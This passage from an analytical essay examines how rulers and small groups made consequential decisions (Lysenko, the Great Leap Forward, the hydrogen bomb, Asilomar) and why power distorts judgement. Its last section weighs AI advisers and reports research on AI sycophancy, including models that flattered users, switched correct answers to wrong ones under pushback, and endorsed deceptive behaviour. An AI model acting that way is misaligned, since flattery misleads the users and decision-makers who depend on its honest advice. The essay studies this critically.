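The authorities had received plenty of contrary advice. In 1929, leading breeders recommended thorough tests of Lysenko's first technique, which was to chill seeds before sowing them. The government instead ordered its immediate use in 1931. By 1935 the technique had proved impractically laborious and sometimes harmful, which Lysenko blamed on enemies. In 1940, the police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, after a complaint from Lysenko and his ally Isai Prezent, and Vavilov starved to death in prison. After the war, biologists sent the Central Committee a great many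 letters about Lysenko's methods.

An episode from April 1948 is the best evidence that Stalin himself was decisive. Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the Central Committee's science section, criticised Lysenko in front of party officials. Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign, but Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*. Since the party official responsible for science had opposed Lysenko, the party might not have banned genetics without Stalin.

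Borinskaya and colleagues nevertheless think that Lysenko was bound to win. The Cold War had made anyone with foreign sympathisers suspect, and the government needed someone to blame for a famine that had killed about two million people. But these pressures took effect through Stalin's decisions, and he also happened to believe in the inheritance of acquired traits. A better argument against Stalin's importance is that Nikita Khrushchev, a very different ruler, supported Lysenko too. Any Soviet leader with a failing farm system might have liked the promise of quick harvests. Stalin was probably decisive for the 1948 ban, but less so for Lysenko's overall influence.

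The ban worked quickly. Only 8 of the 56 speakers at the session defended genetics, and 7 of them later recanted. Universities and institutes dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or were demoted. Officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains that researchers had spent years breeding. The grain losses are harder to estimate, because collectivisation, drought and war also damaged Soviet farming.

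Genetics remained largely suppressed for 16 years, though the policy weakened before then. In 1952 Stalin allowed a journal to criticise Lysenko, and he might have dropped Lysenko had he lived. After Stalin died in 1953, Lysenko won over Khrushchev with new promises. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including senior figures in the nuclear programme, signed a letter against Lysenko. He lost the presidency of the academy, and physics institutes began to shelter genetics laboratories, but he kept his political protection until Khrushchev fell in October 1964. The ban had filled farming schools and institutes with people who owed their careers to it, so the official who had chaired the 1948 session was still able to run the academy from 1965 to 1978.

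Stalin's power over science was limited both abroad and at home. Genetics research continued in other countries, and Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA in Cambridge in 1953. Even Soviet-controlled East Germany mostly ignored Lysenko's theory. Within the Soviet Union, Party ideologists planned a similar session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and only the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. The state needed physicists who could build a working bomb, and a failed test would have been much harder to blame on saboteurs than a poor harvest.

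### Mao and the Great Leap Forward

Lysenko's ideas also reached China. He denied that plants of the same species compete with each other, which made it seem sensible to sow seeds very close together. Mao Zedong promoted close planting in 1958 as part of the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to multiply China's output of grain and steel within a few years. Peasants had to leave the fields to build dams and smelt iron in backyard furnaces. Chinese grain output fell by more than a quarter at its lowest point, according to *Epigenetic legacy of early-life undernutrition*. Mao's error came partly from the same ideas as Stalin's, so the two are not wholly separate examples.

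The party leadership supported the campaign, but Mao was the driving force. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, two of his most senior colleagues, had slowed an earlier rush for growth in 1956, and Mao made them criticise themselves for it. Local officials then competed to report impossible harvests, probably in part out of ambition and fear. *The Great Famine* relates that Chen and the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, visited the countryside in early 1959 and concluded that the figures were inflated.

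That summer, at a party meeting in Lushan, Peng put his criticisms to Mao in a private letter. Mao had himself told officials to lower their targets a few months earlier, but he treated the letter as an attack, dismissed Peng and started a purge of supposed rightists. *Great Leap Forward* links the purge to even more false reporting. The timing was disastrous because the state collected grain after the autumn harvest, and deaths peaked the next spring. If Mao had listened at Lushan, he could still have reduced the amount of grain the state demanded that autumn.

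*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates from 16.5 million to 45 million deaths, and the historian Yu Xiguang has put the figure at 55 million. Researchers most often mention about 30 million, according to *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?*. The estimates differ partly because the records are poor and researchers have to guess how many people would have died in normal years. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by 1 per 1,000 removes about 2.6 million deaths from a four-year total. Frank Dikötter, the source of the 45 million figure, used party archives that earlier researchers hadn't seen, but critics think his assumed normal death rate is too low.

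The false reports are only part of the explanation. Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state took its share, the countryside as a whole still had almost three times the food needed to prevent mass deaths. They also found that death rates were higher in provinces that produced more food per person, the opposite of what one would expect. They argue this happened because planners set each region's quota in advance, took a larger share from productive regions, and couldn't adjust when the harvest fell short.

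In an invented example, two regions each need 100 tonnes of grain. One normally grows 200 tonnes and the other 120, so planners set quotas of 90 and 10 tonnes, which should leave each region with 110. Then both harvests fall by a fifth. The more fertile region grows 160 tonnes, hands over 90 and keeps only 70. The other grows 96 tonnes, hands over 10 and keeps 86. Both regions go hungry, and the more fertile one is worse off, although together they grew 256 tonnes and needed only 200.

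Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths to this mechanism, and they cite a study that attributes about 16 per cent to political radicalism. The mechanism doesn't require a foolish ruler, and the Soviet Union had already suffered a comparable famine under central planning in 1932–33. Some people might therefore have died after a bad harvest under a different Chinese leader too. But the Leap caused much of the fall in the harvest, and Mao's more cautious colleagues would probably not have attempted it on that scale. In *China's great famine* (1999), Vaclav Smil judged the causes of the famine to be overwhelmingly ideological. Ideology does seem to explain the size of the disaster, though not every mechanism behind it.

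The Chinese Communist Party began to retreat from the Great Leap Forward in late 1960, and the famine was largely over by 1962. The policy did not last as long as the Soviet ban on genetics, but it did far more damage because the deaths it caused were irreversible, whereas the Soviet laboratories could eventually reopen.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials began to argue about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". This much more powerful weapon would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. The members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, told President Harry Truman that they could not settle the matter alone, in a memorandum published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

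The Commission's scientific advisers had already met to consider it. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, expected the new weapon to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs. It thought a concentrated effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. None of the eight members present wanted to build it. Six recommended an unconditional promise never to do so, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi would have made the promise depend on the Soviet response. The committee still supported other work on atomic weapons, and its report called for more research into tactical weapons and a possible expansion of the production of bomb material. On military grounds, the members argued that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate if the Soviet Union ever used the new weapon.

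Truman also heard from people who wanted the bomb, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Commission. On 31 January 1950 he met the three officials he had asked to advise him. By one participant's account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and approved the work within minutes. The debate had been largely secret, so hardly anyone else had a chance to object.

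In November 1952, the United States tested a hydrogen device with a yield of about 10 megatons, nearly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a similar type of weapon three years later. Both countries still have such weapons, so in one sense the decision to build them has lasted for more than 75 years.

Truman's decision may not have changed the long-term outcome. The Soviet Union had begun its own high-priority programme at about the same time. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness, and would have pressed on. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, worked out two alternative histories, the one he thought most probable and the worst he found plausible. The United States still tests a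 hydrogen bomb in both. York concluded that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically correct, because waiting would have carried little risk.

If York and Sakharov are both right, Truman changed the date of the hydrogen bomb and perhaps lost a small chance of an agreement, but he did not decide whether the weapon would exist. His choice is also not a clear case of poor judgement. He wanted to avoid falling behind the Soviet Union, and his choice was defensible given that aim and what he knew. The General Advisory Committee had doubted that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb within a decade, but it did so in six years.

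The power to order the use of nuclear weapons is even more concentrated than the power to build them. Building the hydrogen bomb took thousands of workers and years of funding that Congress could have refused. In September 1948, Truman's National Security Council reserved the decision to use atomic weapons for the president, and this is still American policy. The president can consult advisers but doesn't need their agreement, and the defence secretary has no veto. Officers may refuse an unlawful order, but the military trains them to carry out an authenticated one within minutes.

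In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from President Nixon, who was close to resigning. Schlesinger had no clear legal power to demand this. No president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so nobody knows how reliably anyone would stop a reckless order.

### The scientists who paused at Asilomar

Small groups can also err on the side of caution. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. *Asilomar Conference* describes how participants at a 1973 scientific meeting warned of the danger in a letter, and how a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists in 1974 to suspend the most dangerous experiments. The committee also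 called for an international conference and a permanent advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

The conference met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues report in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. About 140 people came, most of them scientists in the field. They agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that would require better-sealed laboratories for riskier experiments, and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. They also agreed to defer some experiments. James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, argued against binding rules, but the majority rejected their permissive advice. The NIH issued guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them within a few years as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

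Admirers treat Asilomar as proof that scientists can restrain themselves, and researchers in a competitive field did take the unusual step of stopping promising experiments before anyone had been hurt. But it is hard to know whether they prevented any harm. If the hazards were as small as they later appeared, there would have been no disaster without the conference either, so the good outcome is weak evidence for the method. The decision to pause was still not a mistake, because nobody knew in 1974 that the hazards would appear so small, and a delay of several months was a minor sacrifice to guard against possible harm.

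Critics also object that the organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans, arguably the most important questions. Others suspect that the scientists wanted to avoid stricter laws. Both objections could be true even if the scientists sincerely cared about safety, but they suggest that a small group of experts tends to address the part of a problem it knows best.

The rules held partly because the NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them. Private companies followed them voluntarily. The Soviet government was building up a secret biological weapons programme that would use the same techniques, and the agreement at Asilomar could not stop it. Twenty-five years later, Russo observed in *Reconsidering Asilomar* that regulating biotechnology had not become any easier.

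### Would somebody else have done it?

If inventions come once the conditions for them exist, it may matter little who makes or forbids them. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that such "multiples" are the normal pattern in science, and that many apparent exceptions are cases in which a second researcher gave up after hearing of the first one's success. He still saw a role for genius, but defined a genius as someone who made many discoveries that several lesser scientists would otherwise have made between them.

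Merton's data are less decisive than they look. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples, of which 179 had two independent discoverers and 51 had three. Suppose that each possible discovery attracts μ successful discoverers on average, and that luck alone determines how many it really gets. The numbers then follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent chance events, which gives:

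discoveries with three discoverers ÷ discoveries with two = μ ÷ 3

Since 51 ÷ 179 is about 0.285, μ is about 0.85. The share of possible discoveries that nobody makes is then e^(−0.85), or about 43 per cent. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used this kind of reasoning in 1979 to show that chance could produce many multiples even if no particular discovery was inevitable. But the simple model predicts almost no discoveries with six or more discoverers, and Merton found 11, so some discoveries were probably much closer to inevitable than others.

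The hydrogen bomb looks like a multiple, an invention that several people or groups arrive at independently. Soviet physicists arrived at a workable design a few years after the Americans, and British physicists soon followed. But the evidence from multiples concerns inventors, who need little more than an idea and some equipment. It is weaker evidence about projects that need a ruler's money or permission. For example, captains could not have launched a treasure fleet of 20,000 people privately, however many of them had the idea.

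Europe's political divisions limited the harm that one ruler's refusal could do, because a rejected project could find another patron. Jared Diamond made this case in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). The king of Portugal and several other possible sponsors turned Columbus down, and the Spanish monarchs also refused him before they agreed. In China, by contrast, a single court could end overseas voyages for the whole country. The economic historian Joel Mokyr extends the argument to ideas. The Inquisition condemned Galileo in Rome in 1633, but a publisher in the Dutch city of Leiden printed his last great book five years later. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's economy later grew because no empire ever reunited the continent after Rome fell.

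Political division was not enough, since India was divided for much of its history and did not industrialise first. Mokyr accepts this and thinks that Europe needed a shared community of scholars as well, so that a writer who fled across a border kept his readers. Historians are also explaining a single event, the rise of Europe, which could have had many other causes. There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that exiles and rejected projects could find support elsewhere.

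Columbus is also an awkward example for this argument, because the experts who advised against him were right. He thought that Japan was about a quarter of its true distance away, and he and his crew would have died at sea if an unknown continent had not been in the way. Spain's decision to back him then brought conquest and epidemics to the people who lived there. Europe's political division made it equally hard for one ruler to stop a good project or a reckless one.

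### Which decisions could one person make stick?

The cases differ most in how far the decision reached.

| Decision | Within the decision-makers' control | Beyond their control | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the Ming voyages, 1435 | No more great state fleets | Merchants went on trading illegally | The rest of the dynasty, about 200 years |
| Soviet ban on genetics, 1948 | Research and teaching largely stopped | Genetics advanced abroad | 16 years, with some relaxation from the mid-1950s |
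| Great Leap Forward, 1958 | Tens of millions of deaths, on most estimates | Little direct effect | About three years, but the deaths were permanent |
| American hydrogen bomb, 1950 | A successful test within three years | The Soviet Union built one too | More than 75 years so far |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | A pause, then safety rules | Secret Soviet weapons work continued | Months for the pause, a few years for the strictest rules |

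A ruler could stop a technology at home if it depended on the state for money or permission, and if the people who wanted to pursue it couldn't leave. Soviet geneticists in 1948, for example, could work only for the state and could not freely emigrate. None of these decisions stopped a technology worldwide, and it is hard to think of any ruler who has done so.

Starting something was easier, but one person's decision to start it was less likely to change the outcome. Truman's order succeeded because thousands of people were willing to carry it out. His choice made less difference than Mao's because another government was already trying to do the same, while no rival of Mao's was about to attempt a Great Leap.

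A ruler's decision outlasts him if his successors share his reasons or if he has destroyed what they would need to reverse it. How long a decision lasted depended little on the ruler's power. Yongle was one of the strongest Ming emperors, but his voyages stopped within months of his death. Officials acting for a child emperor made a more durable choice when they broke up the ships. Stalin's ban on genetics survived him because his successor also liked Lysenko and because the geneticists' jobs had gone to their opponents.

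Mao's decision had the worst effects, even though he began to abandon the policy within three years. Ending the policy could not bring back the people who had starved. A presidential order to use nuclear weapons would be a more extreme case of the same problem, because in less than an hour it could harm people in many countries who had no say in choosing the president.

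## Why people with great power may judge badly

Stalin and Mao both rejected good advice, and there are reasons to expect other powerful people to make similar errors. People who win great power may be unusual to begin with. Those around them may hide bad news, and power may make them overconfident.

### Who seeks power and who wins it

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits played a part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history, and that such people often rise to power. *Risks from malevolent actors*, by 80,000 Hours, uses the term "dark tetrad" for these three traits and Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others.

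Most of this argument concerns malice rather than poor judgement, but narcissism can also cause errors. Someone who overestimates his talents will attempt things he can't do and see little reason to ask for advice.

In 2015, Emily Grijalva and colleagues pooled many studies of ordinary managers and found that narcissists were somewhat more likely to become leaders, largely because they tend to be extraverted, but on average were no better or worse at leading. A 2019 review by Karen Landay and colleagues found only a weak link between psychopathic traits and becoming a leader. These findings may not apply to dictators. Most managers have a boss who can sack them, and a civil war or a party purge may favour ruthless people much more strongly than an office does.

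Overconfident people can be overrepresented among rulers even if their attempts to take power fail more often. Suppose that 1,000 army officers could attempt a coup and 100 of them are overconfident. Twenty of the overconfident officers try, but only 18 of the other 900 do, because careful officers wait for a good opportunity. If a quarter of the overconfident plotters and half of the careful ones succeed, 5 overconfident officers and 9 careful ones become rulers. Overconfident officers then make up about 36 per cent of the rulers, although they were only 10 per cent of the officers who could have attempted a coup.

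One reply is that the struggle for power selects for skill. In the same invented example, overconfident officers are more than half of those who try to take power but only about a third of those who succeed. Real careers can also reward competence. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2015) found that Chinese provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted, though mainly if they also had personal ties to the top leadership.

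The skills that win power are often the wrong ones for using it, so I find a ruler's rise to power only partly reassuring about their judgement. Stalin outmanoeuvred every rival in his party, yet he backed Lysenko's false theory of heredity. A ruler who has survived several long shots may also mistake luck for judgement, and the people who lost similar gambles won't be around to correct him.

### What people keep from a ruler

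The Roman emperor Nero was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else. Greek cities sent him every available prize for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, uses Nero to illustrate how a dictator can command applause but can't find out whether people mean it. The more people fear him, the less he learns about what they really think, so a very powerful ruler may have more reason to feel insecure than a weak one.

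Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turn this into a model. A popular ruler always receives public support. An unpopular one also receives it with probability q, which rises with repression because frightened people pretend. If p is the chance that the ruler is popular before anybody cheers, then:

P(popular | cheering) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose a ruler starts with a 50 per cent chance of being popular. In a mild regime where q is 0.2, cheering raises that chance to 83 per cent. Where q is 0.95, cheering raises it only to 51 per cent, so the ruler learns almost nothing from it.

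Wintrobe's conclusion does not quite follow, because a repressive state also has its police ready. Gehlbach and colleagues find that a very repressive ruler sends them out every time, with little extra effort, and survives. In the mildest regimes, the ruler and his opponents both have good reason to believe the cheering is sincere. A ruler between these extremes is in danger, because he may gamble that the support is real while his opponents gamble that it is not. They think this happened to Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania, who expected support from a crowd in Bucharest in December 1989, was visibly shocked when it jeered, and was dead within four days. A ruler can reduce the danger by holding partly free elections, since a win may convince the opposition not to challenge him.

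The ruler in this model is perfectly rational and knows how little the cheering means, whereas Nero made the worse error of believing it. Either kind of ignorance could affect decisions about a technology. A company head who punishes delays may be told that every safety test went well, whether or not he realises that his engineers are afraid to report failures.

Subordinates may tell a ruler what he already believes even when they don't fear him. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) describes ordinary employees doing this with their managers. Suppose a general's scouts count 100,000 enemy soldiers, and he knows that the ruler expects 40,000. If the ruler has no independent count and rewards reports that sound right to him, the general does better by reporting 60,000. The ruler could pay him the same whatever he reports, but that would remove his reason to send out scouts as well as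 his reason to lie.

Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. This may work in a company whose employees can enforce their contracts in court. It is less helpful to a dictator's adviser, because the dictator can promise to reward honesty and then change his mind when he hears the news.

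### Why a frightened ruler picks worse advisers

Dictators often have intelligence services, councils and professional staff, so it is puzzling that they still make what look like unforced errors. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, argue that a ruler who fears losing power has a rational motive to appoint less able people. Their model works as follows:

1. The ruler is either safe or in danger, and doesn't know which.
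2. An aide investigates, and his finding is right with probability θ.
3. If the aide reports danger, the ruler takes costly precautions and survives.
4. If the aide hides the danger, a ruler who really is in danger falls and the opposition rewards the aide. If the ruler survives anyway, he punishes the aide for lying.

An aide who has found signs of danger will betray the ruler if the opposition's reward is larger than:

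R* = w + ((1 − q)(1 − θ) ÷ (qθ)) × (w + π)

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a ruler is in danger, his aide's pay is 1 and the punishment for lying is 9. An aide who is right about the danger 80 per cent of the time will betray the ruler for any reward above 3.5, while one who is right 90 per cent of the time will do so for any reward above 2.1. The better aide will accept a smaller reward because he is surer that the ruler will fall, and so fears punishment less.

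Suppose also that the opposition's offer exceeds 3.5 in 17 per cent of cases and 2.1 in 35 per cent. The ruler falls if he is in danger and the aide either misses it or hides it. With the less able aide, the ruler's chance of falling is ½ × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.17), or about 17 per cent.

| | Aide who is right 80% of the time | Aide who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest tempting reward | 3.5 | 2.1 |
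| Chance he hides a danger he has found | 17% | 35% |
| Chance the ruler falls | 17% | 21% |
| Chance the ruler pays for precautions | 42% | 33% |

The better aide saves the ruler money, while the worse one keeps him safer. With these numbers, the ruler should hire the better aide if losing power would cost him less than about 2.3 times as much as the precautions. If it would cost more than that, he should hire the worse one. (Above about 3.5 times, he should take precautions every time and do without an aide.)

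Repression gives a ruler more reason to choose loyal aides over competent ones. If he has executed his opponents, he can expect his successor to execute him, so losing power becomes more dangerous. Loyal aides are less likely to betray him, but they give worse advice, which increases the risk of a fatal mistake. Egorov and Sonin therefore predict that a dictator may start out with brilliant advisers and end up with mediocre ones. They report that Vladimir Putin gave senior posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, and that before invading Ukraine in 2022 he ignored experts who did not fully support the war.

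The model fits this case less well than the paper's title implies. It explains how an aide might trick a ruler, and nobody seems to have tricked Putin into invading Ukraine. To apply the model to the invasion, Egorov and Sonin argue that a ruler who picks weak aides for safety also gets weak advice on everything else. That is plausible, but it is not part of the mathematical model. In a 2013 column for The Moscow Times, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of them called an earlier version a "toy model" that can give a rough idea of how things work but not a precise forecast.

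In a rival model by the political scientists Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev, the ruler appoints the most competent general available and keeps him in check by giving him fewer resources. Such a ruler would hear good advice but might have a weak army. An ageing dictator can choose well, as Francisco Franco did when he brought capable economic reformers into his government in the late 1950s. Egorov and Sonin point out that repression in Spain had fallen sharply by then, as their theory would suggest.

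The best data on whom such regimes recruit come from Argentina. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel studied all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit at the centre of the dictatorship's kidnappings and killings. An otherwise average infantry officer had a 9 per cent chance of serving in the battalion if he graduated at the bottom of his class, compared with 2.5 per cent if he graduated at the top.

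This only partly supports Egorov and Sonin, because Scharpf and Gläßel attribute the pattern mainly to the officers' careers. The army forced out officers it repeatedly passed over for promotion, so a weak graduate could rescue his career by volunteering for unpleasant work that better officers avoided. The regime had reasons to accept such volunteers but did not have to seek them out. The officers' poor marks did not stop the battalion from making thousands of people disappear. The finding matters for rulers' judgement because the battalion also processed intelligence from the rest of the security forces, so comparatively weak officers decided what the junta learned about its own country.

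### What power does to the person who has it

Even when decision-makers get honest advice, power may make them less likely to take it. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies. In the first, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated the professionals' willingness to take advice. In the other three, people made a judgement, received advice and could then revise their answer. More powerful people took less advice in all four studies, apparently because they were more confident. In the fourth, they also gave less accurate final answers.

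*Power and overconfident decision-making* (Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports similar results from five experiments. The experimenters made people feel powerful by asking them to recall a time when they had power over somebody, or by giving them the senior role in a task. These participants placed too much trust in their own knowledge and lost money as a result. The effect disappeared when their power was not on their minds, and when the experimenters made them feel incompetent. This suggests that feeling powerful causes the overconfidence, and that reminding people of their limits might reduce it.

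A simple calculation shows how much accuracy might be at stake. Suppose that a decision-maker and an adviser are equally good at estimating something and make independent errors. If the decision-maker gives the advice a weight of a and her own estimate a weight of 1 − a, the typical error of her final answer, compared with ignoring the advice, is:

√((1 − a)² + a²)

People in such experiments often give advice a weight of about 0.3, which makes the typical error 0.76. If power reduced the weight to 0.2, the error would be 0.82, about 8 per cent larger. This loss is modest when both people are equally well informed, but it is much greater when the adviser is an expert and the ruler isn't.

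It is hard to know how far to trust these experiments, because psychologists have had trouble repeating some well-known results about feelings of power. A 2010 study claimed that holding an expansive "power pose" changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated it in 2015 with 200 people, almost five times as many as in the original. Participants still said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and their willingness to take risks did not change. This failure does not refute Fast and colleagues, who used a different method and asked people to recall an experience of power. But it shows that people can report feeling powerful without behaving any differently.

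A volunteer who remembers being in charge for an afternoon is also very different from a dictator who has been in charge for 20 years. Long experience of power could make its effects much stronger, or the dictator could learn lessons from it that a volunteer never has time to learn.

Evidence about company heads is closer to real power. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate treated chief executives as overconfident if they kept too much of their wealth in their own company's shares when they could have sold. In 2008 they reported that these executives had 65 per cent higher odds of making an acquisition than others did. The difference was largest when the company could pay without raising outside money, which suggests that overconfidence matters more when a leader doesn't need anybody else's consent. The study does not show that power causes overconfidence, since overconfident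 people may be more likely to reach the top.

### Whether a small group does better

The members of a committee can mislead one another, so a committee is not necessarily safer than a single ruler. In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis called this problem *groupthink*. He examined American failures such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and argued that close-knit groups under stress come to value agreement more than a realistic look at the alternatives. Members keep their doubts to themselves, and each takes the others' silence for agreement. Isolation from outsiders and a leader who announces his preference early make this worse.

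Janis's theory of groupthink is famous, but the evidence for it is mixed. He chose his cases knowing how they had ended, and some later historians found that President Kennedy's advisers had argued and calculated more than he supposed. Laboratory tests have given the theory only patchy support. In an early test by Matie Flowers in 1977, groups whose leader stated a preference at the start proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. But how close-knit the group was, which is central to Janis's theory, made no clear difference.

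A simpler problem, for which there is better evidence, is that groups mostly discuss what everybody already knows. Imagine three advisers comparing two plans. Plan A has three advantages, and all three advisers know about them. Plan B has six, but each adviser knows about a different two. Each adviser therefore knows of more advantages for A than for B, and arrives at the meeting in favour of A. If they shared everything they knew, they would choose B. In 2012, Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies with this kind of design and found that groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full facts.

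No one in this example is afraid or flattering a leader. If a powerful chair spoke first in favour of A, the advisers would have even less reason to mention the facts that only they know.

Bénabou's *Groupthink* presents an economic model in which people can choose to ignore bad news because they enjoy feeling hopeful. When one person's denial makes things worse for the others, the truth becomes more painful for them and they are more tempted to deny it too. Denial that makes others better off tends not to spread. In a hierarchy, a boss's decisions affect subordinates more than theirs affect the boss, so delusion and realism both spread from the top down. If this model is right, making one leader face the facts may do more good than training everybody below in critical thinking.

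### Which autocracies start wars and lose them

War offers a rough test of all these mechanisms together, because starting a war is a distinct decision with a visible result. In a 2012 article and the book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks sorted autocracies by whether other senior figures can punish the leader and whether the people around him are civilians or soldiers.

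Weeks found that civilian regimes with a powerful elite, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, were no more likely to start conflicts than democracies were. Military juntas started more, and so did personal dictatorships, in which nobody could remove the leader. Personal dictators also did worse in the wars they started. Her explanation is that men who take power by violence tend to think that violence works, and that they surround themselves with people who depend on them and won't contradict them.

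A ruler who starts a war and loses it may still have judged his own interests correctly. Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of Argentina's junta, fell from power within days of losing the Falkland Islands to Britain in 1982. Saddam Hussein lost Kuwait in 1991 but ruled Iraq for another 12 years. Weeks found that leaders who answer to an elite, as Galtieri did, are generally more likely to lose office after a defeat than personal dictators like Saddam. If defeat would do a personal dictator little harm, a war with a 30 per cent chance of success may be a good gamble for him even though it is a terrible one for his country, and better advice would not stop him from starting it.

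Some of the difference between regimes probably comes from bad judgement, since Saddam did not want his army destroyed. Weeks's result for Soviet-type regimes is the more useful part for understanding other kinds of decision. Their leaders were neither democrats nor especially kind, but a dozen or so colleagues who could dismiss them seem to have been enough to make them careful about war.

### Would AI advisers help?

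An AI adviser could remove some of these problems. In Egorov and Sonin's model, rulers have to trade competence against loyalty because an able aide may expect a reward from the next ruler. An AI system with no career to protect could be both very competent and loyal, although the ruler would have to trust whoever trained it. It could also read every field report instead of a summary that five layers of officials had softened.

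Its predictions might also be good. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI models and people estimate the probability of future events. The test uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, and 0.101 for the best AI model it had tested. From the rate of improvement, it projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95 per cent range from December 2025 to January 2028.

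AI can also improve people's own forecasts. In a 2024 experiment, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people forecasting questions, and those who could consult an AI assistant were at least 23 per cent more accurate than a control group. Even an assistant instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates improved people's accuracy. Perhaps people benefit from discussing a question with almost anybody. But if a tool helps people even when its advice is poor, they may find it hard to tell good advice from bad.

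The drawback is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. It arises much as it does in Prendergast's theory of yes-men. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users so heavily. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

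Researchers measured the tendency more systematically that year. In *SycEval*, Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged three leading models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58 per cent of cases, usually from wrong to right, but in 15 per cent of all cases from right to wrong. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on personal dilemmas and found that they endorsed the user's behaviour 50 per cent more often than human respondents did, even when the user described deceiving somebody. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. They also trusted that model more.

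These results describe models that developers have since replaced, and the figures for current ones may be lower. The last finding is the most worrying in the case of rulers because it concerns what users prefer. If ordinary people prefer a model that agrees with them, a president or company head who can choose between models may too, and could order engineers to adjust any model that kept disagreeing.

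Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, describe a problem that would remain even if the adviser were perfectly candid. Autocrats hope to use machine learning to find out what their subjects think without the risks of open debate or elections, but fear and propaganda have already distorted the data it learns from. The system may then return the regime's own assumptions as if they were objective findings, and decisions based on them produce more distorted data.

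Suppose two provinces contain equal numbers of discontented people, but the police have 60 informers in the first and 40 in the second. If each informer finds one discontented person a year, the system records 60 and 40. It then recommends sending 60 per cent of next year's informers to the first province, where they again find 60 per cent of the people recorded. Each year's records will seem to justify the uneven split, and a more powerful algorithm trained only on those records could not detect the mistake.

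Farrell and colleagues wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and modern language models have learned from far more than one government's files. A ruler could ask one how foreigners see his economy and get a better answer than his ministers would dare to give. But governments can restrict such answers. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require it to uphold "core socialist values", which makes a Chinese model less likely to challenge the party's assumptions. A leader could exempt the model he consults from such rules, but he would first have to suspect that they made its answers less useful.

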